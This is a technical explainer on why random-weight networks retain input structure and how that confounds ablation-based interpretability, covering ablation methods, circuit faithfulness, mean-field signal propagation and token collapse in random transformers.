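# What randomly initialized networks still compute, and how it confounds ablation-based interpretability

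## Ablation, circuits and the comparison with a random network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are initially random, and training adjusts them until the network performs some task well. Before training, the network has learned nothing, but it still computes a definite output for every input, and different inputs generally produce different values inside the network.

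Interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Many of its findings rest on ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a network to see what changes. Researchers usually ablate a part to learn what training built there, so structure that exists without training can mislead them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods, including searches based on ablation, returned plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. How much the random-network cases matter for ablation in general depends on what an ablation experiment establishes.

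### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. These intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Within each layer, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) add to this stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how strongly each position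 should draw on the positions before it, and adds a transformed copy of their information to that position's stream. MLPs work on each position separately.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which much of this research has relied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If x is the residual stream before an attention layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are the layer's heads, the stream afterwards is

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x).

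After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Because each component adds its output to a sum, ablating one head removes only that head's term, and later layers can still use everything the other components added. This follows from the wiring, so it is as true of random weights as of trained ones.

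A random network has the architecture of a trained network, but its weights are drawn at random and never trained. A partly randomized network is a trained network with some of its weights, such as those of a single layer, replaced by random values.

### Three forms of ablation

Let A(x) be the output of some component on input x, and let M(x, a) be the output of the whole model when a researcher overwrites that component's output with the value a. In the notation of Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the common methods differ only in the choice of a:

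- Zero ablation sets a to 0.
- Mean ablation sets a to the average of A over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets a to A(x′), the component's output on some other input x′.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Near the end of the model, they found three attention heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, that place much of their attention on the correct name and raise its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

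Zero ablation of such a head removes its whole contribution. Mean ablation, averaging over similar sentences about other people, removes the identity of the name but keeps the constant part of the signal, which indicates that a name should come next. Resample ablation inserts the signal from one other sentence, so later layers may receive the wrong name instead of no name.

Wang and colleagues preferred the mean because zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's average output as a constant offset. But no choice is neutral, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a small example in which the conclusion depends on the ablation method. The example is a tiny transformer whose weights were written by a compiler to carry out a known program. One of its connections supplies only the positions of the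 tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation makes this connection look necessary because it destroys the position information. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection appears to have no effect.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers usually want to identify a circuit, not just list the important parts. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name.

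Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The measure of behaviour here was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit lowered this difference by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. That percentage depends partly on the ablation method. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the score rose substantially, in one version to a median well above 100%. It fell when they used resampled values instead of means.

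Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, tracing effects backwards from the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm starts at the model's output and tries removing each connection in turn. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, the algorithm leaves the connection out. For a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. A second approach uses the same kind of gradient-based optimization that trains networks to learn a mask, which specifies which components to keep and which to ablate.

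### What a comparison with random networks can show

If an experiment finds that removing a set of heads breaks a trained model's completion of names, the fact that random networks also contain a good deal of structure is no objection to the finding. The experiment compared one trained model with and without the heads, and did not involve a random network. It also could not be repeated on a random network, which completes names no better than chance and so has no performance to lose. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a score based on the model's prediction error. The score was meaningless for the random models because their error was very high with or without the intervention.

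Li and Janson, however, measure damage as the distance of the ablated model's output from the same model's normal output, rather than from the correct answer. By that measure, ablation damages a random network too, because overwriting an activation generally changes the output, but the change does not reflect the loss of an ability.

So the plain ablation result stands: in this model, on these inputs, with this replacement value, the behaviour depends on this part. The trouble is that researchers and readers rarely stop there. Four further inferences are common, and structure that needs no training can undermine each of them:

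1. What the part carries was learned.
2. A circuit found by search was already at work in the model.
3. The size of the damage measures the part's function.
4. A part that can be randomized without harm does nothing.

Even when a model uses information in a component, training may not have put it there. The component can carry useful information simply because the input contained it and random weights did not destroy it. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which express activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on trained and random transformers. In many settings, automatic scores for how well those directions can be explained were similar for both.

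*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a related control with a milder result. It applied a method for finding readable features among the raw dimensions of a model's activations to three trained models and random versions of them. On a scale where chance is 0.50, the random models scored between 0.60 and 0.68 and the trained ones between 0.76 and 0.84. The random models yielded no coherent features. The paper attributes their above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings that survive multiplication by random weights. Here, roughly a third to a half of the apparent signal needed no training, but the coherent features did. Ablating a single trained model cannot separate the two. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, points out that most circuit studies examine one model at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). It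 therefore usually remains unknown when a structure appeared.

Inference 2 concerns the search. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph that is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour, and sufficiency under ablation is a weaker property than use. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either one does. Each circuit passes if faithfulness is the only test, but neither is the full account. Similarly, in their own data, a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer came within 0.1 of the full model's score. The circuit they endorsed was 0.46 away, although the simpler one was easier to show incomplete.

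In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerated every candidate circuit in small networks trained on simple logical functions, and found that several circuits could replicate the same behaviour. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of connections, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the chance of finding a spurious explanation grows with it. In the worst case, the search assembles a behaviour that the intact network never showed. Concerned about this, Conmy and colleagues tested whether their algorithms would also find circuits in networks with scrambled weights.

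The problem with inference 3 is that damage has two sources, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or push later activations into a range that never occurred in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson used optimization to find the constant replacement value that does the least harm. A constant contains no information about the input, so the deletion is complete, and any extra harm from another input-independent replacement must be spoofing. For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 small, this optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods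 was therefore a reaction to the inserted value. A random network also reacts to inserted values, even though its components have no learned function.

The damage from an ablation can also understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name started to do so.

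Inference 4 applies when a researcher puts random weights into one part of a trained network and nothing changes. The part may have been in use even though the result suggests it was idle, because a random layer still mixes its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to them, and the rest of the network may use the output. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested this on ResNets, image classifiers in which blocks of layers add their output to a running signal, much as in a transformer. They trained one version with most blocks frozen at their random starting values, and another without those blocks. On ImageNet, a large image collection, the 152-layer network had an error rate of 31.74% with all blocks trained, 35.75% with the frozen random blocks, and 41.50%, almost six points higher, with those blocks removed.

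This does not always hold. In the 50-layer network, the frozen blocks did worse than no blocks (44.36% against 41.50%), and on the easier CIFAR10 images, using frozen blocks instead of none made little difference for the deeper networks. The other blocks in these experiments were also trained with the frozen ones in place, whereas randomizing a layer after training changes it once the others have already learned. The result refutes the general rule that random layers contribute nothing, but it does not establish which interpretation is right for a given layer.

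### Ways to randomize a network

Researchers test any of these inferences by running the same analysis on a null model, a comparison network built to lack the mechanism they are looking for. "Random weights" can mean several things in a null model.

| Scheme | Destroys | Keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained checkpoint: the weights saved before the first training step | Everything learned, including the scale the weights reached | The architecture and the actual starting values |
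| Fresh weights with matched mean and variance | The learned arrangement of every weight matrix, embeddings included | The average and spread of the weights in each matrix |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | What the attention and MLP layers learned | The trained embedding and unembedding, with their similarities between tokens |
| Permuted weights (a reset network) | The match between weights that produces the behaviour | The trained values themselves, and the typical size of activations at each layer |
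| One layer only | What that layer learned | Every other trained layer |

Heap and colleagues used each of the first three schemes. On several measures, the untrained checkpoint resembled the trained model less than the networks with matched weights did. They suggest this is because weights can grow a great deal during training, which affects how activations build up along the residual stream. A difference between a trained model and its untrained checkpoint may therefore reflect larger weights rather than a learned mechanism.

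Permutation avoids that problem by shuffling trained parameters. Conmy and colleagues shuffle the biases of the MLPs and the query, key and value matrices of the attention heads, which determine where a head attends and what it picks up. They leave the embeddings unchanged, so a reset network is not fully random.

Zhang and colleagues distinguished two ways of randomizing a layer. Re-initialization returns the layer to the values it had before training, while re-randomization draws new values from the same distribution. The two sets of values are statistically alike, but the other layers trained alongside a layer that started from the original values, not the new ones.

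## Theory: what depth preserves in a random fully connected network

If two wide networks have the same architecture, two inputs remain about equally similar after a given number of layers in both, even though each network's random weights were drawn separately. Mean-field theory predicts that similarity by describing a very wide random network with a few averages, such as the typical size of its activations and the correlation between the activations for two inputs. The mathematics is simplest for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer.

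### Why pre-activations are Gaussian

Neuron i in such a network computes

hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(gⱼ) + bᵢ.

The sum runs over the N neurons of the previous layer, whose values are gⱼ. The function φ is the nonlinearity, and hᵢ is the neuron's pre-activation, its value before φ is applied. Common choices for φ are tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) drew each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias bᵢ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_b². Dividing the weight variance by N keeps the typical size of the sum the same at any width.

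For a given input, the earlier layers determine the values φ(gⱼ), and the new weights are independent of them. So hᵢ is a sum of many independent random terms, and by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian as long as a few terms do not dominate. With Gaussian weights, it is exactly Gaussian given the previous layer's values. Its mean is zero because the weights and biases have mean zero. Each neuron has its own weights, so the pre-activations in a layer behave like N independent draws from the same Gaussian.

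In a wide layer, a histogram of those N values therefore has nearly the same shape as the distribution over all possible draws of the weights. This is why a theory of averages over random networks can predict what happens inside one network.

### The recursions for variance and correlation

A Gaussian with mean zero has only one free number, its variance q. The weights are independent, so the products of different terms in the sum average out and only the squares remain. The variance in one layer is then σ_w² times the average of φ(g)² over the previous layer, plus σ_b². Since the previous layer's values are Gaussian too, this gives

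q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and E means the average over it. In the tanh networks that Poole and colleagues simulated, q often settled at a fixed value q* within four layers. After that, the activations contain almost no information about how large the original input was.

Now take two inputs. The same weights act on both, so the two pre-activations of a given neuron are correlated. Call this correlation c. It is 1 if the two inputs produce the same activations and 0 if they produce unrelated ones. Once both variances have reached q*, the correlation in the next layer is

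c′ = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian with variance q* and correlation c. This is the correlation map. Applying it once per layer predicts how similar any two inputs will be at any depth, with no need to know the individual weights.

### Order, chaos and depth scales

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. Whether slightly different inputs move together or apart depends on the slope of the map at that point,

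χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²],

where φ′ is the derivative of φ. If two inputs have correlation 1 − ε for some small ε, their correlation one layer later is about 1 − χ₁ε.

When χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs converge to the same direction. When χ₁ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate and the correlation of every distinct pair tends to a value c* below 1. The boundary, χ₁ = 1, is often called the edge of chaos. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) puts it at σ_w ≈ 1.396 for tanh with σ_b = 0.3, with larger σ_w giving the chaotic phase.

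Poole and colleagues also interpret χ₁ as a stretch factor. When a small random change is made to one layer's activations, each later layer multiplies the squared size of that change by χ₁ on average. An ablation is this kind of change, though often not a small one. With χ₁ = 1.2, ten further layers enlarge the squared change about sixfold, and with χ₁ = 0.8 they shrink it to about a tenth. The change in output after an ablation can therefore depend partly on the scale of the weights and the number of remaining layers, regardless of what the ablated part does.

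Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out how fast the correlation approaches its limit. Away from the boundary, the remaining distance |c − c*| shrinks like e^(−l/ξ) after l layers, with

ξ = −1 / ln(slope of the correlation map at c*).

In the ordered phase, c* is 1 and the slope is χ₁, so a slope of 0.9 gives a depth scale ξ of about 9.5 layers and a slope of 0.99 gives about 100. At the boundary between the phases, ξ is infinite. At depths many times ξ, networks in either phase no longer preserve how similar two inputs were. In the ordered phase all inputs end up nearly identical, while in the chaotic phase they remain distinct, but two that began close together are as far apart as two that began with little in common.

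To test the recursions, Poole and colleagues simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer and three settings of σ_w. The measured lengths and correlations closely followed the predictions, and the correlations took about 20 layers to approach their limit. They also passed a circle of inputs through the layers. The circle contracted in the ordered phase but became a tangled curve in the chaotic phase, where its length grew exponentially with depth.

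Schoenholz and colleagues tested whether the depth scale limits training. They first measured gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight, in random networks 240 layers deep and 300 neurons wide. The gradients shrank exponentially from layer to layer in the ordered phase and grew exponentially in the chaotic phase, at roughly the predicted rates. They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σ_w² between 1 and 4, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, by which point the signal has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The limit did not visibly depend on the dataset, the length of training or the optimizer.

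This complicates interpretability. If networks train well only when information about the input can pass through their random starting weights, then the networks people study tend to have had a good deal of that information in every layer before training.

The same experiments included dropout, which zeroes randomly chosen activations during training. Zeroing 1% of them, with a different random choice for each input, limited trainable depth to about 100 layers. Two copies of the same input no longer produce identical activations under dropout, so c = 1 stops being a fixed point and the edge of chaos disappears.

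### A worked example with ReLU

For ReLU, the standard initialization has no biases and sets the variance of each weight to 2/N. ReLU removes half of the average squared value, and the factor of 2 restores it, so q stays constant from layer to layer. The correlation map then has an exact formula, which Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give in terms of the angle between the inputs. In terms of c it is

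c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

Start with two orthogonal inputs, so c = 0. The first layer gives 1/π, or about 0.32. Putting 0.318 back into the formula gives (0.948 + 0.603)/π, or about 0.49, and so on:

| Layers | Correlation | Angle between the inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 0.32 | 71° |
| 2 | 0.49 | 60° |
| 3 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 4 | 0.68 | 47° |
| 10 | 0.87 | 29° |
| 100 | 0.996 | 5° |

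Depth shrinks the differences in correlation between pairs of inputs. A pair that starts at a correlation of 0.5 reaches about 0.90 after ten layers, and its gap from the orthogonal pair falls from 0.5 to less than 0.03.

Depth still preserves the ranking of input pairs by similarity. The map is an increasing function, so a pair that starts out more similar than another stays more similar at every depth. ReLU without biases also preserves the length of the input, since doubling the input doubles every activation. Convergence is slow because the slope χ₁ is exactly 1 here, which puts the network on the boundary, and 1 − c falls in proportion to 1/l² instead of exponentially.

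This loss can also be described as a constant building up in the activations. If unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.68 after four layers, then about 68% of the average squared activation comes from a vector that is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this vector and mean ablation keeps it, so the two can give very different results even in an untrained network.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, trace the constant to the activation function. They write the correlation map as a sum of powers of c with positive coefficients that add up to 1. For ReLU, the sum begins

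c′ = 0.318 + 0.5c + 0.159c² + 0.013c⁴ + …

The first term comes from ReLU's positive average output and is present for every pair of inputs, however different they are. Subtracting about 0.40 from ReLU's output makes the average zero and removes the term, so depth makes inputs unrelated instead of alike. Orthogonal inputs then stay orthogonal, and with the weights rescaled to keep q constant, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that in wide networks with constant q, no biases and a nonlinear φ, the correlations between inputs that are not multiples of one another decay to zero if and only if φ averages zero over a standard Gaussian.

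### Residual connections slow the loss

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, derived the recursions for fully connected networks with a residual stream. Suppose each layer adds a random ReLU output whose mean square is β times that of the existing sum. Without biases, their equations reduce to

c′ = (c + βR(c)) / (1 + β),

where R is the ReLU map from the worked example. Each layer therefore moves the correlation only a fraction β/(1 + β) of the distance that a plain layer would. With β = 0.1, two orthogonal inputs have a correlation of about 0.24 after ten layers, compared with 0.87 in the plain network.

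With residual connections, 1 − c for ReLU still falls in proportion to 1/l² at large depth, but the constant in front is larger, by a factor of about 120 when β = 0.1. Plain tanh networks approach their limit exponentially (except at the boundary), while residual tanh networks approach theirs as a power of the depth, about l^(−0.36) in the slowest case. A random tanh residual network can therefore be hundreds of layers deep and still be well short of its limit. Yang and Schoenholz checked the tanh predictions against simulated networks with 200 layers of 1,000 neurons each and found very good agreement.

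Correlation alone did not predict how well their residual networks performed after training. For ReLU, the distance between two inputs' activations was a better predictor. That distance can grow even while the angle between the activations shrinks, because the running sum gets longer with every layer. Unlike these networks, transformers have normalization, which controls that length, and attention, which makes the tokens of a sequence more alike by mixing them.

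### A random network as a fixed similarity measure

In a wide network, the product of a last-layer neuron's activations on two inputs x and x′, averaged over all neurons in the layer, is close to a number K(x, x′) that depends on the inputs and the architecture but hardly at all on which weights were drawn. The function K is called a kernel. It measures how similar two inputs are, and the recursions for q and c are a way to compute it. Across random draws of the weights, the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with K as its covariance, up to a constant scale. This is the Gaussian-process description of wide networks, and Schoenholz and colleagues point out that the covariance in their recursion is closely related to its kernel.

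The kernel determines what a linear readout can do. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, with the weights fitted to examples while the rest of the network stays unchanged. When researchers fit these weights by least squares with a penalty on large weights, the readout's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples. The random layers supply only the similarity measure, which is the kernel.

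That measure is richer than similarity between the raw inputs. In the ReLU series, the term 0.5c reflects the input's coordinates, and the term 0.159c² reflects products of pairs of coordinates. If bits are coded as −1 or 1, the product of two input bits shows whether they differ. A linear readout can compute this product from a single untrained, random ReLU layer with enough neurons, although it cannot compute it from the raw bits.

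Poole and colleagues applied linear regression to the outputs of random chaotic networks to fit random functions defined on a circle of inputs. Deeper networks captured rapidly varying detail that shallow ones missed, and widening a network with one hidden layer to 10,000 neurons did not help.

However, fine detail can make it harder for a readout to generalize. Deep in the chaotic phase, an input is hardly more similar to its close neighbours than to any other input, so a readout can memorize its training examples but still predict poorly on new inputs. A deep ReLU network has the opposite problem, because all its similarities are nearly equal and the readout needs large weights to pick out the differences. Readouts from random networks should work best at moderate depth or close to the boundary.

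Poole and colleagues called their random networks "an important null model" for judging trained ones. The kernel helps with that comparison because researchers can use it to predict how much similarity structure the architecture and weight scale should produce.

### Estimating average outputs from the weights

The recursions average over weights, which hides anything specific to one network. For example, every output of a random network is zero when averaged over weights, but an output neuron in one ReLU network usually has a clearly nonzero average over inputs, because of the constant that builds up with depth. The usual way to find this average is to run many inputs through the network.

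Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a way to estimate the expected output of a wide random network from its weights, without running any inputs. Their method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and passes an approximate description of the whole distribution through the network.

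Their simplest version keeps a mean for every neuron and one shared variance. At each layer it does the following:

1. Multiply the vector of means by the weight matrix.
2. Compute each neuron's variance from the shared variance and the squares of its incoming weights.
3. Treat each neuron as Gaussian with that mean and variance, and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU.
4. Average the new variances to get the shared variance for the next layer.

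This closely resembles the recursion for q, but it uses the actual weights and so tracks a separate mean for each neuron. More accurate versions also track the covariances between neurons and then higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the joint distribution departs from a Gaussian.

For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a given small error about N times faster than sampling in a network of width N. They also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256. For the same amount of computation, it did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

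The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, it estimated how often a neuron would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The typical error stayed below 30% even for events expected about once in 570,000 samples.

ARC acknowledges that its methods still "break down as the depth grows" and has opened a public contest to improve them. The contest's warm-up networks had eight hidden layers. Those in the next phase had 32, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the contestants' published techniques.

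The guarantees also hold only for random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the simplest departures from it, but in a trained network some more complicated, specific departures can matter much more. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, selected because it lowers the training error, plus a random part. This is so far only a proposal, but it is close to the separation interpretability researchers would like to make.

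### Finite width and dependent weights

Real networks are not infinitely wide, and small random deviations in each layer add up. Jakub and Nica calculated the effect for ReLU. When the angle θ between two inputs is small, the logarithm of sin²θ falls in each layer by about

2θ/(3π) + 2/N.

The first term, which is the infinite-width prediction, shrinks with the angle, but the second does not, so at any finite width the angle eventually shrinks exponentially. The terms are equal at θ = 3π/N, which is about 2° for a width of N = 256. Under the infinite-width theory, the angle reaches this value after roughly N layers. At ten layers and width 256, the second term is less than a tenth of the first. Mean-field theory therefore describes the average network well when depth is small compared with width.

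Infinite-width theory is a poor guide to how much random networks differ from one another, because at infinite width they do not differ. Jakub and Nica simulated 5,000 random networks of width 256, each with two inputs at an initial angle of 0.1 radians (about 6°). Their formula implies that by layer 30 the angle typically varies across networks by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and the simulated distribution matched their prediction. A single random network is therefore a noisy baseline for small differences between inputs.

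Width also affects the phases. Tamai and colleagues found that very narrow tanh networks were ordered at every weight scale they examined, so chaos appears only with enough neurons. At a width of 50, though, the behaviour was already close to the infinite-width prediction. Dunbar and Aaronson's result about nearly independent outputs requires much more width, which for most activation functions must grow exponentially with depth.

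The other main assumption is that the weights are independent of one another and of the values they multiply. Training breaks this independence because every update makes the weights depend on the data and on the other layers. Permuting the trained weights largely restores it, although a few very large weights could still dominate a sum and make it less Gaussian.

A single random layer inside a trained network meets the assumption because its weights are independent of what the earlier trained layers compute. The correlation map therefore applies to that layer and predicts how much of its inputs' similarity structure will survive. But the map does not predict whether the later trained layers, which never adapted to the random layer, can use what survives.

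## Theory: what a random transformer keeps of its input

The correlation map compares two inputs that pass through a fully connected network in separate runs. A transformer processes all the tokens of a sequence together, using the same weights at every position and mixing the tokens through attention. Tokens in one sequence therefore replace the separate inputs of the fully connected theory. The relevant quantity is the cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal.

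In rank collapse, every pair of token vectors reaches a cosine similarity of 1, so later layers can hardly distinguish the tokens. The name refers to the matrix of token vectors, which has rank one when all its rows point in the same direction.

### Attention averages tokens together

An attention head gives each position a weighted average of vectors from the sequence, and these averages differ from one another less than the vectors being averaged. *Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) analyzes how fast the differences shrink in a network of attention layers without residual connections or MLPs. Let R be what remains of the token vectors after subtracting the same vector from all of them, chosen to make the remainder as small as possible. For small enough weights, each layer roughly cubes the size of R. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after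 one layer and a billionth after two.

R is cubed because it enters three times. Two of the factors come from the attention scores. Each score is a product of two token vectors, and only differences between tokens make attention weights differ from one position to another. The third factor comes from the vectors that the head averages.

Residual connections counteract the collapse because they carry a copy of the input past every layer. Dong and colleagues showed that some settings of the weights then preserve the differences between tokens at any depth. MLPs only slow the collapse, and layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard length, does not prevent it. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) shows that with typical random weights, residual connections prevent complete collapse at any finite depth, but the cosine between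 tokens still rises within a few layers. It approaches 1 as depth grows, unless each layer's output is scaled down in proportion to 1/√depth.

Noci and colleagues also explained why collapse hinders training. If all tokens are identical, attention outputs the same average whatever its weights are, so the gradients for the query and key matrices are zero and the head cannot learn where to attend.

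### Attention scores as random energies

These calculations by Noci and colleagues assume that every position attends equally to all the others. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption, but they averaged the numerator and denominator of the attention formula separately, an approximation that fails when the query and key weights are large. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) also dropped the assumption of uniform attention in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*.

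If a_ts is the score between positions t and s, the attention weight is

A_ts = exp(a_ts) / Σᵤ exp(a_tu).

In a network with random weights, the attention scores are Gaussian random numbers. The softmax then has the same form as the Random Energy Model from statistical physics, in which each state of a system has a random energy and a probability proportional to an exponential of that energy. Giorlandino and Goldt used this match to solve the case of very long sequences. They wrote the standard deviation of the scores as β√(log T), where T is the number of tokens and β measures the scale of the query and key weights.

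For orthogonal tokens of standard length, behaviour changes at β = √2, above which the few highest scores dominate the sum in the softmax denominator. Because the exponential favours high scores, most of that sum's expected value comes from scores near β² log T. In a sequence of T tokens, about T^(1 − β²/2) have scores that high. With 1,024 tokens, that is 32 tokens at β = 1 but only one at β = √2.

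Below the critical scale, attention spreads over so many tokens that every position receives nearly the same average. Without residual connections, a single layer then causes rank collapse in a very long sequence. Above the critical scale, each position attends to only a few tokens, and which ones depends on the random weights. Giorlandino and Goldt call this entropy collapse, because concentrated attention has low entropy. At β = 1.8, their formula gives attention as concentrated as an equal spread over about five tokens, even in a sequence of thousands. The tokens stay distinct, but attention starts out concentrated on arbitrary positions and training becomes unstable.

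In real sequences the change is gradual and begins at about half the critical scale. The critical scale rises as tokens become more alike. For normalized tokens it is √(2/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the cosine similarity between them, so it rises from 1.41 at ρ = 0 to 2 at ρ = 0.5.

A head that attends sharply to a few tokens may therefore have learned nothing. At the usual starting weights, networks are far below the critical scale and their attention is almost uniform. But training can enlarge the query and key weights, and a reset network keeps the trained values in shuffled order. Its heads could then attend much more sharply than those of the untrained checkpoint, even though their patterns would be no more meaningful.

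### Residual strength and the 60-layer test

To include residual connections, Giorlandino and Goldt multiply the existing stream by a strength α before adding the attention output. When attention is uniform, the layer adds the same vector to every token, and a cosine of ρ between normalized tokens becomes

ρ′ = ρ(α² + v) / (α² + vρ),

where v is the scale of the value weights. With v = 0.2, as in their experiments, a cosine of 0.30 rises to 0.34 for α = 1 but only to 0.31 for α = 2. The MLP that follows applies the ReLU correlation map, softened by its own residual connection. Repeating both steps predicts the cosine at any depth.

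They tested the predictions on BERT-style transformers, which read text in both directions and learn to fill in hidden words, using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. At the usual scale of query and key weights (β ≈ 0.02), a 60-layer model with α = 1 suffered rank collapse and failed to train, while models with α = 1.5 and α = 2 trained. The measured cosines closely followed the predictions. Models with β = 1.8 failed at all three residual strengths. These had only 12 layers, a depth at which rank collapse could not explain the failure, so the evidence on entropy collapse comes from these shallower models rather than the 60-layer runs.

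BERT normalizes the residual stream after every addition, while GPT-2 and most later language models normalize only the input to each layer (pre-norm). In Giorlandino and Goldt's theory, tokens in pre-norm models collapse much later. Causal attention, in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions, also limits the collapse. Early tokens average over too few others to become alike, so only tokens late in a long sequence collapse. Longer sequences generally make the collapse worse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) traces this effect of length to one dominant direction in random attention matrices and proposes projecting it out.

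Some earlier proofs that tokens cluster assumed that every layer has the same weights. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) showed that, in a model with attention but no MLPs, tokens can cluster even when every layer and head has its own random weights.

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) analyzes newer designs that replace layer normalization with a tanh-like function. With layer normalization, the cosine between tokens tends to 1 at great depth, while with the replacement it settles below 1. But small changes grow much faster with depth in the tanh-like networks, and on a set of small photographs these networks failed to converge beyond a certain depth, while models with layer normalization trained at every depth tested.

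### Different sequences also become alike

Rank collapse concerns tokens within one sequence, but an ablation experiment usually compares different sequences. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 2,000 random inputs to an untrained 12-layer model in the style of GPT-2. The final vectors at the last position had an average cosine similarity of 0.46 across sequences. With only the MLPs it was 0.25, and with only attention it was almost zero.

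The MLPs create the similarity because their activation function, like ReLU, has a positive average output. Attention then amplifies it. If T vectors share a common part and are otherwise independent, averaging them keeps the common part and cancels much of the rest. A second random ReLU layer would raise the cosine between unrelated inputs from 0.32 to 0.49. Averaging over the sequence instead raises it to T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for 128 tokens.

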